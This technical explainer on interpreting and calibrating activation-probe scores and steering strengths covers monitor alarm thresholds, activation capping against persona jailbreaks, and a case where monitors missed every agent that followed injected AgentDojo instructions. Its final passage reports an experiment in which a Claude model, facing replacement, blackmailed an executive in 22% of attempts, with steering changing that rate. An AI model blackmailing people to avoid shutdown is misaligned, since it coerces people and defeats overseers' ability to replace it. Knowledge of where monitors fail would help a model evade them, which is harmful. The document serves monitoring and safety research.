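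The plot shows cosines scaled using one minimum and one maximum per model, taken over all layers and both kinds of answer. This preserves the relative size of the gaps at different layers, and the two groups of trials separate in the middle layers. Scaling each layer separately would have made every layer fill the range from 0 to 1, so a layer with tiny, meaningless differences could have looked as spread out as an informative one. Scaled values still can't be compared between models, because each model has its own minimum and maximum.

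The main weakness of min-max scaling is that the whole scale depends on two texts, the ones with the lowest and highest scores in the reference set. Our text has a scaled fear value of 0.81 when the reference set contains ordinary texts with scores from 0.7 to 2.3. Adding a single horror story with a score of 5.9 to the set lowers our text's value to 0.25.

The range also tends to widen as the reference set grows, even without unusual texts. Among 100 normally distributed scores, the highest averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and among 10,000 it averages 3.9. A text two standard deviations above the mean would score about 0.90 with the smaller set and 0.76 with the larger one. New texts can also score below 0 or above 1. Replacing the extremes with, say, the 1st and 99th percentiles makes the scale much more stable.

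### Scaling between class means

The class-mean scale sets the average score of texts without the concept to 0 and the average score of texts with it to 1. Unlike a z-score, it doesn't depend on how common the concept is in a larger collection. The scaling also removes the constant background in the scores and the effect of the direction's length.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used this scale to measure personality traits such as extraversion. They prompted a model to express a trait, to avoid it, or to behave neutrally, and averaged the activations over its answers. With v = μ(express) − μ(avoid), the position of the neutral behaviour is

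c = [μ(neutral) − μ(avoid)]·v / (v·v).

This is the class-mean formula applied to the neutral mean. Ma and colleagues then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

To convert c to a personality score from 0 to 100, they had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the answers to the "express" and "avoid" prompts. The final score is

avoid rating + c × (express rating − avoid rating).

With ratings of 10 and 90 and c = 0.4, for instance, the score is 42.

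Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement with ten sets of prompts and compared it with two personality questionnaires and with direct ratings of open-ended answers. Their method varied least for every trait. The extraversion scores for Qwen-2.5-7B illustrate the gain in stability, and also how much the methods disagreed:

| Method | Mean score | SD across prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 47.5 | 10.5 |
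| 120-item questionnaire | 66.7 | 12.8 |
| Rated open-ended answers | 58.8 | 15.3 |
| Interpolation between class means | 42.9 | 2.5 |

The low variation is useful for repeated measurements, but it isn't evidence that 42.9 is the right value, because a method that always returned 50 would have no variation. Ma and colleagues accept that the rating model's preferences can affect the absolute scores, and their main claim is only that the method reduces variation between prompts.

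Neutral behaviour may not lie on the line between the two class means. Suppose the "avoid" mean is (0, 0) and the "express" mean is (10, 0). Neutral means of (4, 0) and (4, 30) both get c = 0.4, although the second is 30 units from the line. Reporting the distance from the line would reveal this difference. Reporting c before limiting it to the range from 0 to 1 would also help, because a neutral value of −0.3 means that the model avoids the trait more by default than when instructed to, and replacing it with 0 hides that.

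Like the midpoint used as a zero point, the scale depends on how extreme the two classes are. If the frightened texts in our example had averaged 4.4 instead of 2.8, the same fear score of 2.0 would have scaled to 0.25 instead of 0.50. If the two means are close together, the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any noise.

### Thresholds at a fixed false-positive rate

Researchers often set a monitor's alarm threshold to limit false positives. To allow 5% false positives, they collect texts without the concept and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those texts' scores. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) includes a stricter threshold for a probe that detects errors, set at the 99th percentile of scores on error-free samples. This gives very few false positives but misses more errors.

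To limit misses, a researcher can set the threshold from the positive examples instead. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) sets each threshold at the 5th percentile of 595 scores from harmful examples, so about 95% of those examples score above it. This method doesn't control the false-positive rate, which depends on how the harmless texts score.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes one problem with a fixed false-positive rate, which is that false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. If a monitor has n independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 23% for five chances, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The reference set should therefore consist of whole tasks if a false alarm on any step would interrupt the task.

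Estimating the threshold reliably also takes many reference texts. Suppose a researcher sets it at the highest of m reference scores. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores fell in the lower 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ᵐ. For this probability to be at most 5%, m must be at least 59. By the same calculation, a 1% false-positive rate requires 299 texts. The texts must be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few to establish even a 10% rate with 95% confidence, so Gao set no threshold.

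A third problem appeared when Gao monitored an AI agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Gao ran each case ten times and used monitors to predict from the activations whether the agent would carry out those instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at a threshold intended to give false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once.

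A score can have a high AUROC and still detect no positives at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all pairs of one positive and one negative example, while a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring negatives. If 94% of negatives score 0, 6% score 10 and all positives score 5, the AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to detect the positives also flags 6% of the negatives, so if the false positive rate is limited to 5%, no positives are detected.

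Gao's thresholds didn't transfer well to new cases either. Two monitors set for a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases. The AgentDojo result comes from a stress test with few positive cases. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text did better, detecting 64% and 72% of positives at thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.94, only slightly higher than that of the monitor that detected nothing.

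### Choosing the reference set

The right reference set depends on the question. Ordinary conversations are the natural comparison for finding distressed users among all the users of a chatbot, and our text's fear score would be unusually high among them. Other crisis conversations are more useful for deciding which callers to a crisis line need help first, and the same score would be unremarkable among those.

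If the two sets are combined, the z-scores depend on the proportions of the mixture. In an equal mixture, the mean fear score is 1.85 and the standard deviation is 0.53, which gives our text a z-score of 0.3 for fear. Its z-score for joy is 1.0. With nine ordinary texts for every crisis conversation, the z-scores are about 1.2 for fear and 0.6 for joy, so fear is again the higher of the two. A large general collection of text is always a mixture of this kind, with proportions that depend on how someone assembled it, so it isn't a neutral reference either.

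The reference texts should resemble the new texts in language and format, apart from the difference under study, and should be scored at the same layer and token position. The texts used to find the direction are a poor reference set, because the direction usually separates them better than it will separate new ones. Zou, Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring trials with different concepts and prompts from those they used to compute their directions.

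When scores track a change over time, the reference set should stay fixed. If a developer recomputed the 99th percentile from each new model version's transcripts, about 1% of transcripts would exceed it every time, even if deception became ten times as common. With a fixed reference set, the share of flagged transcripts would rise. But an old set gradually stops resembling current text, so it helps to report scores against both an old and a recent set.

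### Pooling over tokens

So far each text has had a single score, usually made by pooling the scores of its tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several ways of pooling, including the mean, the maximum, the last token and a softmax-weighted average, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. Another option is to take the mean over every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens and keep the highest mean.

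Some studies, such as *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), pool the activations before computing a score. The order changes the result when taking the maximum of a dot product, but not when taking the mean. For example, with u = (0.6, −0.8), tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.6 and −0.8, so the maximum score is 0.6. Taking the maximum of each entry first gives (1, 1), which scores −0.2.

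Taking the mean score over a text dilutes brief signals. Suppose ten tokens score 6 for fear and all the others score 1. The mean is 1.5 in a text of 100 tokens and 1.05 in a text of 1,000, while the maximum is 6 in both. The mean and maximum can also disagree on real text. *ContextBench* (2025) found that texts with the highest maximum activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature often had fairly low mean activations.

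Averaging over a long text can dilute a few high-scoring tokens, which may explain why maxima do well on long texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared pooling methods for detecting false statements in long answers. With Mistral-Nemo, the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points when answers could have up to 256 tokens and by 12.1 points when they could have up to 1,024. The prompts and the proportion of false answers also differed between the two conditions, so length may not fully explain the larger gap. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes with softmax weights raised too many false alarms on long inputs, and replaces the weighted average with the highest-scoring token.

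The maximum score tends to rise with text length, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose only 1% of harmless 100-token texts exceed a threshold. If token scores are independent, a harmless 10,000-token text is equivalent to 100 such texts, so its probability of exceeding the threshold is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

In practice, the scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the increase smaller, but it is still large enough that maxima should be compared with a reference set of matched length. If transcripts vary widely in length, the researcher can sort the reference set into length bands and compute a separate percentile or threshold for each. The same precaution applies to Anthropic's method of flagging transcripts by their maximum feature activation, because calibrating on shorter transcripts would cause too many flags.

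### The upper tail of token scores

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined why the maximum works so well for detection. They used images and texts in which people had marked where each concept appears, and scored every token (for images, a small patch) with a concept vector.

On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of tokens inside a marked region scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without the concept. But most images with the concept contained at least one token above that level. Goldberg and colleagues call the few tokens with extremely high scores SuperActivators.

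The 98th percentile would be too low as a threshold for whole images. If an image without the concept has 100 tokens with independent scores, there is an 87% chance that at least one scores above it. Goldberg and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose a higher threshold for each concept, and predicted that the concept was present if any token scored above that threshold. The table gives results for a Llama model with vision, measured by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected).

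| Dataset | Highest token | Mean | Last token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (photographs) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces (photographs) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| GoEmotions (emotional text) | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The highest token gave the best result on all six datasets in this comparison, beating the next-best method by up to 14 points. The last token gave poor results, so the fact that its activation can reflect the whole text is a weak reason on its own for measuring there.

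Detection was usually best when only the top 5 to 10% of scores from marked tokens exceeded the threshold. A lower threshold included more tokens that belonged to the concept, but also too many that didn't. Fixing the share at 10% beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets, so the method doesn't require careful tuning for each concept.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the long upper tail to attention. In a simplified model, one attention head updates the concept score of token i by

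sᵢ → sᵢ + λ(αᵢ₁s₁ + αᵢ₂s₂ + …),

where λ is a positive constant and the attention weight αᵢⱼ increases with the product sᵢsⱼ. Tokens with high scores attend more to other tokens with high scores, and so gain more from the update. As long as the scores receiving attention are skewed upwards, the gaps between high-scoring tokens grow faster than the rest. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens, the high-scoring tokens all receive nearly the same update and their relative differences shrink. The theory takes the initial skew as given and doesn't explain where it comes from.

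Sparse-autoencoder features were an exception. Detection with them was competitive, but about equally good whether the threshold admitted a small or a large share of the marked tokens. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because autoencoder training already encourages sparse activations. The 5 to 10% rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for projection scores, but not for features like those in Anthropic's monitoring.

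## Measuring and setting the strength of steering

The usual way to steer a model is to add a multiple of a concept vector v to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv.

The coefficient α sets the strength of steering, but its effect also depends on the lengths of v and h. An α of 2 can therefore have no visible effect in one experiment and produce incoherent text in another.

### Why the coefficient is not comparable

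If v is an unscaled difference in means, its length is the distance between the mean activations of the two example sets, which varies between concepts. With α = 2, steering adds a vector of length 6 if v has length 3, and a vector of length 20 if v has length 10. Replacing v with the unit-length direction u removes this variation, and α is then the length of the added vector.

That still doesn't make α comparable between layers or models, because activations get longer with depth and differ greatly in length between model families. Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 8 at right angles to an activation of length 20. The relative strength, which is the added vector's length divided by the activation's, is 0.4, and the activation turns by arctan(0.4), or about 22 degrees. If the activation has length 100, the same vector has a relative strength of 0.08 and turns it by less than 5 degrees.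 The next block receives a normalised copy of the activation, so its output depends more on the angle than on the absolute length of the added vector.

The effect of steering also depends on the starting angle between the activation and u. If an activation of length 20 has a cosine of 0.5 with u, adding 8 units raises its component along u from 10 to 18 and leaves the perpendicular component at 17.3. The activation turns by 16 degrees and becomes 25% longer, compared with 22 degrees and 8% when it starts perpendicular to u. With a starting cosine of −0.5, it turns by 23 degrees and becomes 13% shorter.

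### Four ways to set the strength

The simplest alternative to a bare α is a fraction of the average activation length at the layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computes difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours and rescales all the vectors at a layer to their average length m. The relative strength is then

η = |α| m / r,

where r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. If m = 6 and r = 30, an α of 1.5 adds a vector of length 9, so η = 0.3.

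The very long activations at the start of a text can inflate r. In the earlier example of 100 activations, where the first has length 100 and the others have length 1, the average length is about 2, so a nominal relative strength of 0.2 is about 0.4 for the ordinary tokens. Using the median or leaving out the outliers avoids this.

A second option is to use a fraction of each token's own length, as Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) do in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. Two tokens at the same angle to u then turn by the same amount, however long their activations are. The third option sets the rotation directly, for example 15 degrees towards u. The fourth sets the final score and works out the change each token needs. To give every activation a projection score of t, for instance, the update is

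h′ = h + (t − u·h)u.

The table compares the four options on two tokens. Token A's activation has length 20 and is at right angles to u. Token B's activation has length 100 and a cosine of 0.5 with u. The average length is 60. The target in the last row is a cosine instead of a projection.

| Setting | A turns by | A's final cosine | B turns by | B's final cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 of the average length | 31° | 0.51 | 6° | 0.58 |
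| 0.2 of the token's own length | 11° | 0.20 | 9° | 0.63 |
| Rotation of 15° | 15° | 0.26 | 15° | 0.71 |
| Target cosine of 0.6 | 37° | 0.60 | 7° | 0.60 |

A fixed rotation turns B as far as it turns A, even though B already had much more of the concept. A target changes B very little. The two tokens turn by very different amounts under the first and last settings, so a paper that uses either should report how much the changes vary across tokens as well as the setting.

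The strength can also depend linearly on the current activation. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the weights of a small Qwen model to improve its mathematics. They argue that the edit is equivalent to pushing activations along a fixed direction with this kind of variable strength. If a matrix W turns an input x into Wx, adding the matrix vsᵀ to W changes the output to Wx + (s·x)v. The dot product s·x sets the strength of the push along the fixed direction v for each token. Wang and colleagues report that training the "sensing vector" s can improve the edit further.

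None of these units measures how much of the added vector belongs to the concept. Xenos and colleagues showed this on ten AxBench concepts by taking about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. The concept vector, computed as the concept's mean minus the average of the class means, then had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction for that topic. At a relative strength of 0.4, such a vector adds 0.34 of the activation's length along the topic direction and 0.21 at right angles to it. The steering score was 46% lower than with balanced examples. Projecting the vector onto directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes reduced the cosine to 0.07 and gave 88% of the score obtained with balanced examples.

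### Six operations at matched angles

In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six steering operations that use the same difference-in-means direction, u. The target is γ, the cosine between the steered activation and u.

| Operation | What it does to an activation | Keeps the length | Same final cosine for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Adds αu, with one α for all tokens | No | No |
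| Rescaled addition | Adds αu, then restores the original length | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | Adds αu, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Fixed rotation | Turns it towards u by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Target rotation | Turns it until its cosine is γ | Yes | Yes |
| Scaled target rotation | Does the same, then multiplies the length by β | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For the three operations that don't give every token the same cosine, they searched for the strength at which the average cosine equalled γ. The comparison is therefore matched only on average for these operations, but token by token for the other three.

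Matched addition needs a different α for each token. If an activation has length r and starting cosine c, its component along u is rc, and its perpendicular component is r√(1−c²). Addition changes only the first. To reach a cosine of γ, the ratio of the two components has to become γ/√(1−γ²), which gives

α = r [γ√(1−c²) / √(1−γ²) − c].

If an activation starts perpendicular to u, steering increases its length from r to r/√(1−γ²), an increase of 15% when γ = 0.5 and 40% when γ = 0.7. Target rotation reaches the same direction but keeps the original length, so it shrinks the component perpendicular to u, by 13% and 29% respectively.

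Aparin and Gaintseva steered seven models towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxicity, at every token, in a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They measured damage by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. The table shows how results changed with γ and the length multiplier β. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and the task gain is in percentage points.

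| Target γ | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.5 | 4.8 |

The best compromise in this table is around γ = 0.3. Raising γ to 0.5 adds about a point to the task gain, but perplexity rises from under twice the baseline to at least six times the baseline. At 0.7, the task gain shrinks.

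Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability, because raising β from 1 to 1.2 at γ = 0.7 cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and had little effect on the task. But perplexity was still 84 times the baseline, so the model remained broken. The finding is more useful at γ = 0.5, although the improvement there is smaller. At γ = 0.3 and below, length hardly matters.

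The other comparisons also complicate this conclusion. Matched addition and target rotation differ only in final length, and at high targets matched addition had much lower perplexity and kept more of the model's general knowledge. Plain and rescaled addition also differ only in length, yet they behaved almost identically. Fixed rotation and rescaled addition both leave the length unchanged, but fixed rotation had far higher perplexity at high targets. How the change is spread over the tokens evidently matters at least as much as whether the length changes.

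Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesise that a longer activation has more capacity to hold the concept alongside everything else. Another possible explanation is that the extra length limits how much later layers, disrupted by a strong intervention, can disturb the residual stream, since a block's output rotates a long activation less than a short one.

The same study found that a cosine and a length do not fully specify an intervention. Aparin and Gaintseva kept both fixed and turned the perpendicular part of the steered activation by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23% on average, and by more when they turned that part towards directions in which activations vary widely.

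### Activation capping

Activation capping sets a limit on the score and changes only the activations that are past it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual assistant persona. They computed the axis by subtracting the mean activation of a model playing a range of other characters from its mean activation as the default assistant. With u as the unit vector along this axis, the update is

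h ← h − u · min(u·h − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold. If the score u·h is at least τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the update adds exactly enough of u to raise the score to τ. Take the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the activations A = (4, 3) and B = (10, 0) from the first section, whose scores are 4.8 and 6. With τ = 6, B stays as it is, while A gains 1.2u and becomes (4.72, 3.96). In terms of the assistant persona the threshold is a floor, and the cap is on movement away from the assistant.

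Lu and colleagues set the threshold τ at the 25th percentile of projection scores from a large collection of the model's responses. Percentiles are comparable across layers, even though the raw scores differ in scale. This threshold leaves three-quarters of the reference activations unchanged. If the scores are normally distributed, the rest move by an average of 0.6 standard deviations. Adding more role-play to the collection would lower the threshold and weaken the intervention.

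Applying the cap over a band of consecutive layers in two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks, which ask the model to play a character who will comply, by about half or slightly more. Scores on capability benchmarks fell little or not at all. Capping suits several layers better than plain addition does. Adding a vector at eight layers changes the activations eight times, whether or not each change is needed, whereas a cap does nothing at a later layer if the earlier ones have already raised the score enough. The drawback is that capping also affects legitimate requests that take the model below the threshold, which may include some fiction.

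### Strength within a capability budget

Another way to choose a strength is to decide how much damage is acceptable and then steer as hard as that allows. Raj calls the resulting trade-off a behaviour-capability frontier and measured it for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination. The procedure had three stages:

1. For each behaviour, choose the layer where steering most changes the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in two-choice questions.
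2. At that layer, test α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Keep the values for which the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stays within the budget on each of three benchmarks, and choose the one with the largest behavioural effect.
3. Fix the layer and α, then measure both the effect and the loss on new questions.

The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points of accuracy. Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 cases for each budget. The procedure chose α = 0 when no other value was both useful and within budget.

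| Budget | Cases with a non-zero α | Of these, effect and budget both held on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The behavioural effect was easier to reproduce on new questions than compliance with the budget. Across all non-zero settings, the average change in probability was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. Of the 24 settings at the 1-point budget, 23 kept their effect on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the budget.

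As Raj acknowledges, the other 15 settings, which failed the 1-point budget, may not have damaged the models. Suppose steering flips 5% of the answers on a benchmark of 1,500 questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The true loss is zero, but the lower confidence bound is typically about 1 point below the measured change, so the setting fails about half the time on that benchmark alone.

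A budget protects only the abilities it covers. At the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 10 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the decline was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Xenos and colleagues instead constrain the text, reporting the highest concept score at which fluency and adherence to the prompt both exceed 85%. This criterion would catch rambling or irrelevant answers but could miss fluent answers with wrong arithmetic.

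In Raj's data, relative strength is a good rough guide to side effects but a poor guide to the intended effect. Across the 56 settings, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the damage to language modelling, but random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on behaviour. In a separate test, Raj steered with each behaviour's vector at a relative strength of exactly 0.2 and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 near 42% of the models' depth, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the six other depths tested. The same relative strength can therefore have several times as much effect at one layer as at another.

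### Whether effects grow with strength

Normalisation should make the effect of steering level off in the same way as the cosine score. If an activation starts at right angles to u, adding a vector along u with relative strength η and rescaling the result to length one gives a component of η/√(1+η²) along u and 1/√(1+η²) along the activation's original direction.

| Relative strength | Component along the concept | Everything else |
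|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

At low strengths, doubling η nearly doubles the concept's share of the input to the next block. Raising η from 1 to 2 increases that share by only a quarter and reduces everything else by more than a third. This is a reason to expect gains to slow and damage to accelerate, as in the results for γ above.

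The idea that more of the vector means more of the concept is compatible with levelling off but harder to reconcile with a reversal, which Raj found with ordinary difference-in-means vectors. The steered models wrote open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each behaviour, and a language model rated the answers from 0 to 4 with no indication of which came from a steered model.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
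|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only flattery changed as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination increased it as much as steering towards it did, even though Raj had chosen the strengths because they moved two-choice answers in the intended direction. One possible explanation is general damage to the model, since a disrupted model may invent more facts whichever way it is steered. Nobody checked the ratings against human judgement, and in a few cases a steered Llama model never finished its answer, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

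Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also describes a non-monotonic effect from steering with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". Such a vector could plausibly make risky actions more likely while also making the model more likely to treat an action as a risk to avoid. If the second effect overtakes the first as the strength increases, the risky behaviour rises and then falls. A test at a single strength would therefore be misleading, so a study needs to test several strengths in each direction before it can claim that a feature promotes or prevents a behaviour.

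### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt's experiments of November 2026 challenge the link between strength and amount more directly. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four coefficients by gradient descent. Adding v multiplied by the first coefficient steers a language model towards one task, such as writing responses with negative sentiment. Each of the other coefficients steers it towards a different task, and only that task. This contradicts the idea of intensity as scaling, which holds that a longer vector means more of the same feature. Reading a score as an amount depends on that idea.

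In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task. Under the linear picture, adding vectors combines their effects, so the sum should have produced the first two tasks together.

Very simple non-linear functions can behave like this. Let x be the amount of a vector in the activation, and suppose a later layer computes

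f(x) = max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3).

This function is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, returns to zero at x = 3 and stays there. Four such functions with different ranges could trigger four behaviours at four strengths. Likewise, if y is the amount of a second vector, max(0, x + y − 1) is zero when only one vector is present in amount 1, and equals 1 when both are. This possibility is not surprising, because transformers contain many non-linear units. Hewitt's contribution is to demonstrate it in common language models with ordinary steering goals.

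An obvious objection is that these optimised vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent searched thousands of dimensions for vectors with strange properties, so finding some doesn't show that the difference in mean activations between angry and calm texts has the same properties. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is about the features a network uses, and an optimised vector may not be one of them.

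Hewitt anticipates this objection but sees no reason to regard averages of activations, or the features of sparse autoencoders, as more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. Averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and the trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. Hewitt therefore argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it formally and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may really be linear.

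Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* provides some indirect support for this answer. If a steering vector represents a concept, breaking it down into sparse-autoencoder features should recover the feature for that concept. Shukla tested vectors from four steering methods on 950 concepts at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. But the problem may be with the features rather than the vectors, because autoencoder features chosen by their labels also did poorly at detecting concepts in AxBench.

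The reply about naturalness still has some force, because an existence proof does not establish how common such vectors are. It also suggests a testable definition, in which a steering strength might count as natural if the steered activation's score stays within the range that ordinary text produces along the same direction, for example between the 1st and 99th percentiles. The definition would fail to exclude the counterexample if all four of Hewitt's coefficients fell within that range, but the reply would be much stronger if only one did. An activation that passed this test could still be unnatural as a whole, because its other features might be combined in an unusual way. The test also would not resolve the problem with the hallucination vectors, which come from ordinary averages and still raised the behaviour in both directions.

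## What a high score can be taken to mean

A transcript's score at the 99th percentile for "desperate" could mean at least four different things, even if nobody disputes the direction, the zero point or the reference set.

| Reading | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The text contains words or scenes associated with desperation | High scores on desperate passages in kinds of text that played no part in finding the direction |
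| Relevance | The model represents desperation as relevant to the situation, whatever words the text uses | Scores that change with the meaning while the wording stays almost the same |
| Upcoming behaviour | The model is about to write or act as a desperate person might | Scores taken beforehand that predict the behaviour, and steering that changes it |
| Lasting state | The model, or the character it plays, remains desperate while the text is about other things | Scores that stay high through unrelated text and belong to one speaker |

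A dictionary entry for "desperate" mentions the concept without describing anyone who is desperate. A model can also represent a user's desperation just before writing a calm reply, or write one desperate line for a fictional character with no desperation persisting afterwards.

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues bears on all four readings.

### Whether the vectors respond to words or to meaning

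The researchers first scored many documents and chat logs, and found that the highest-scoring passages for each vector illustrated the matching emotion. The vectors therefore apply beyond short stories written by the model. But angry passages usually contain angry words, so this result is compatible with the mention reading.

A harder test used 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog died that morning. The matching vectors generally scored high at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The "loving" vector also scored high on all 12 messages, even those about an eviction notice and a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues connect this with the model's tendency to give empathetic replies, so the score at this token may reflect the reply more than the message.

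The best evidence for the relevance reading comes from prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user has taken Tylenol for back pain, and the dose ranges from safe to dangerous. In another, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. In early layers, the scores for the two doses showed no clear systematic difference. In later layers, the "terrified" score was higher for 8,000 mg, especially at the colon before the reply. The user expresses no fear in either version, so a detector of frightened words would score both the same.

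Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, the vectors responded to an emotion word whether the user claimed to feel the emotion or denied it. By the late layers, the score for the negated version had fallen almost to zero. A high score from an early layer may therefore show only that the text mentions the emotion, even when a score from a later layer of the same model supports a stronger reading.

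### Preferences and what they show about behaviour

The preference experiment from the first section used 64 activities, which gave 4,032 ordered pairs. The researchers converted the model's choices to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The ratings ranged from 521, for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack, to 2,885, for openly admitting uncertainty.

Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" score correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. Each score therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in ratings, which leaves many exceptions. For example, work that the model finds "genuinely boring" had a higher blissful score than being trusted with something important (0.023 against 0.009) but a much lower rating (1,159 against 2,465).

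For the steering test, the researchers added a vector to the descriptions of only half the activities, at a relative strength of 0.5. The blissful vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over an equally rated one would now be chosen about 77% of the time with the blissful vector and 15% with the hostile one. These two vectors are among the 35 used to calculate the correlation of 0.85 in the first section.

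The evidence that the vectors influence stated preferences is stronger than the evidence that bliss in particular does so. A language model rated how pleasant each emotion is, or its valence. These ratings correlated at 0.76 with how closely each emotion's score tracked preference. Much of the result could therefore come from a general distinction between good and bad that the blissful and hostile vectors both contain.

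Some of the 212 points may also come from the model losing track of what the activity was at a steering strength of 0.5. When the researchers steered with the blissful vector and asked for a description of defrauding elderly people, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity" at a strength of 0.3. At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. This can't be the whole explanation, because the hostile vector had the opposite effect at the same strength.

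Scores along the two vectors correlated with preference at every layer tested, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. So a score from a late layer can predict a choice even though changing the activation there would hardly affect that choice.

### Scores before a reply or an action

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as a cheerful plan to drive through the night without sleep. Emotion scores at the colon just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. Activations at the colon evidently contain information about the coming reply that the message alone does not. But the replies were scored with the same vectors, so the correlation doesn't show that people would find them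 loving or nervous.

Experiments on harmful actions avoid this circularity because they measure what the model does. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played Alex, an assistant that learns from company emails that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector at a relative strength of 0.05 raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting it at the same strength reduced the rate to zero. Adding the "calm" vector also reduced the rate to zero, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%.

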